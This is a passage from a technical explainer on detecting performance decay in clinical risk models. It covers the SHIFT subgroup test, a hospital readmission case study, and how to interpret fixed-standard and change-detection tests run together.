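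When nobody knows which group to watch, the test has to find it. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called SHIFT that does this by comparing two data sets, such as last year's patients and this year's. The null hypothesis is that performance has not worsened by more than a tolerance in any subgroup above a minimum size. SHIFT uses half of the data to estimate which patients' predictions have become worse, then tests that group on the other half. It runs separate tests for changes in outcomes given the covariates and for changes in the mix of patients.

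When only outcomes in a small region of the covariates changed, SHIFT detected the problem in 56% of simulated data sets, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of whether distributions differ. Each simulation had 8,000 records from before the change and 8,000 from after it. To match this sample size, a hospital with 1,000 discharges a month would need eight months of data from each period, and it would still miss a problem like this almost half the time.

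Singh and colleagues also applied SHIFT to a readmission model that they trained at an academic hospital and then used at one serving mostly disadvantaged patients. The model's accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall, but by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 42% of patients at the second hospital. The test pointed to the number of emergency visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this discrepancy, which recalibration would have missed, the test no longer detected a significant loss from the change in patient mix.

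In these experiments, SHIFT measured accuracy rather than calibration. It could detect the offsetting shift, because the share of type A patients whom the model misclassifies rises from 20% to 30%. But accuracy can improve while calibration worsens. If a group's predicted risk stays at 0.7 while its true risk rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the error rate falls from 30% to 20% and the Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.17, although the prediction is now 0.1 too low. SHIFT also compares only two periods, so a hospital that repeats it every month would have to adjust for repeated testing. Dolin and colleagues want such before-and-after tests to become standard for clinical AI, but they list finding the most affected subgroups as an open problem.

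### Running both kinds of test

A hospital can run a test against a fixed standard and a test for change on the same patients. For a group with a predicted risk of 0.85 and a tolerance of 0.02, the possible results are:

| Fixed standard | Change | Most likely meaning | Example of true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | No strong evidence of a large error or a change | 0.85 throughout |
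| Alarm | No alarm | Miscalibration at deployment | 0.80 throughout |
| No alarm | Alarm | A change that leaves the error within the tolerance | 0.87, then 0.84 |
| Alarm | Alarm | Drift, perhaps on top of an older error | 0.85, then 0.80 |

If the fixed-standard test raises an alarm and the test for change does not, the team can use all the records since launch to estimate a correction. But it should first check that the test for change could have detected drift. Suppose the group's risk fell from 0.85 to 0.80 after its first 200 members. After 800 more, the expected difference between the event rates before and after the fall is only 1.7 standard errors. It would stay below two however many patients followed, because the early rate remains uncertain. With so few records from before the fall, the lack of an alarm from the test for change is almost no evidence that the error has been present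 since launch.

Both tests must also examine the same groups. Suppose the fixed-standard test checks type A separately, while the test for change pools all patients. After the offsetting shift, only the fixed-standard test would raise an alarm. The team would conclude that the model had always been wrong about type A, and if they based a correction on all the records, it would be too small.

An alarm from the test for change alone may mean that calibration has improved, because PITMonitor and the score-based CUSUM detect improvements as well as decay. The team can tell which occurred by comparing event rates before and after the estimated change. An improvement still needs attention if the hospital has already corrected the model. If the hospital lowered the group's predictions from 0.85 to 0.80 and the true risk then rises to 0.84, the correction now makes the predictions too low.

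When both tests raise alarms, the causes may be separate, such as an old error in one group and new drift in another. Within one group, the team should also measure how much of the error is new. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 0.85, and the true risk was 0.80 at launch and is now 0.75. Half of the ten-point error was there from the start, so reversing a recent change in care would remove only the other half.

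The two tests must share the 5% false alarm limit. At a level of 2.5%, an e-value test signals when its capital reaches 40, instead of 20 at 5%. The test for change is especially useful after the team has confirmed an old error but before it has enough data to correct it. During that time, the fixed-standard test keeps signalling the old error, while the test for change can still detect a new one.
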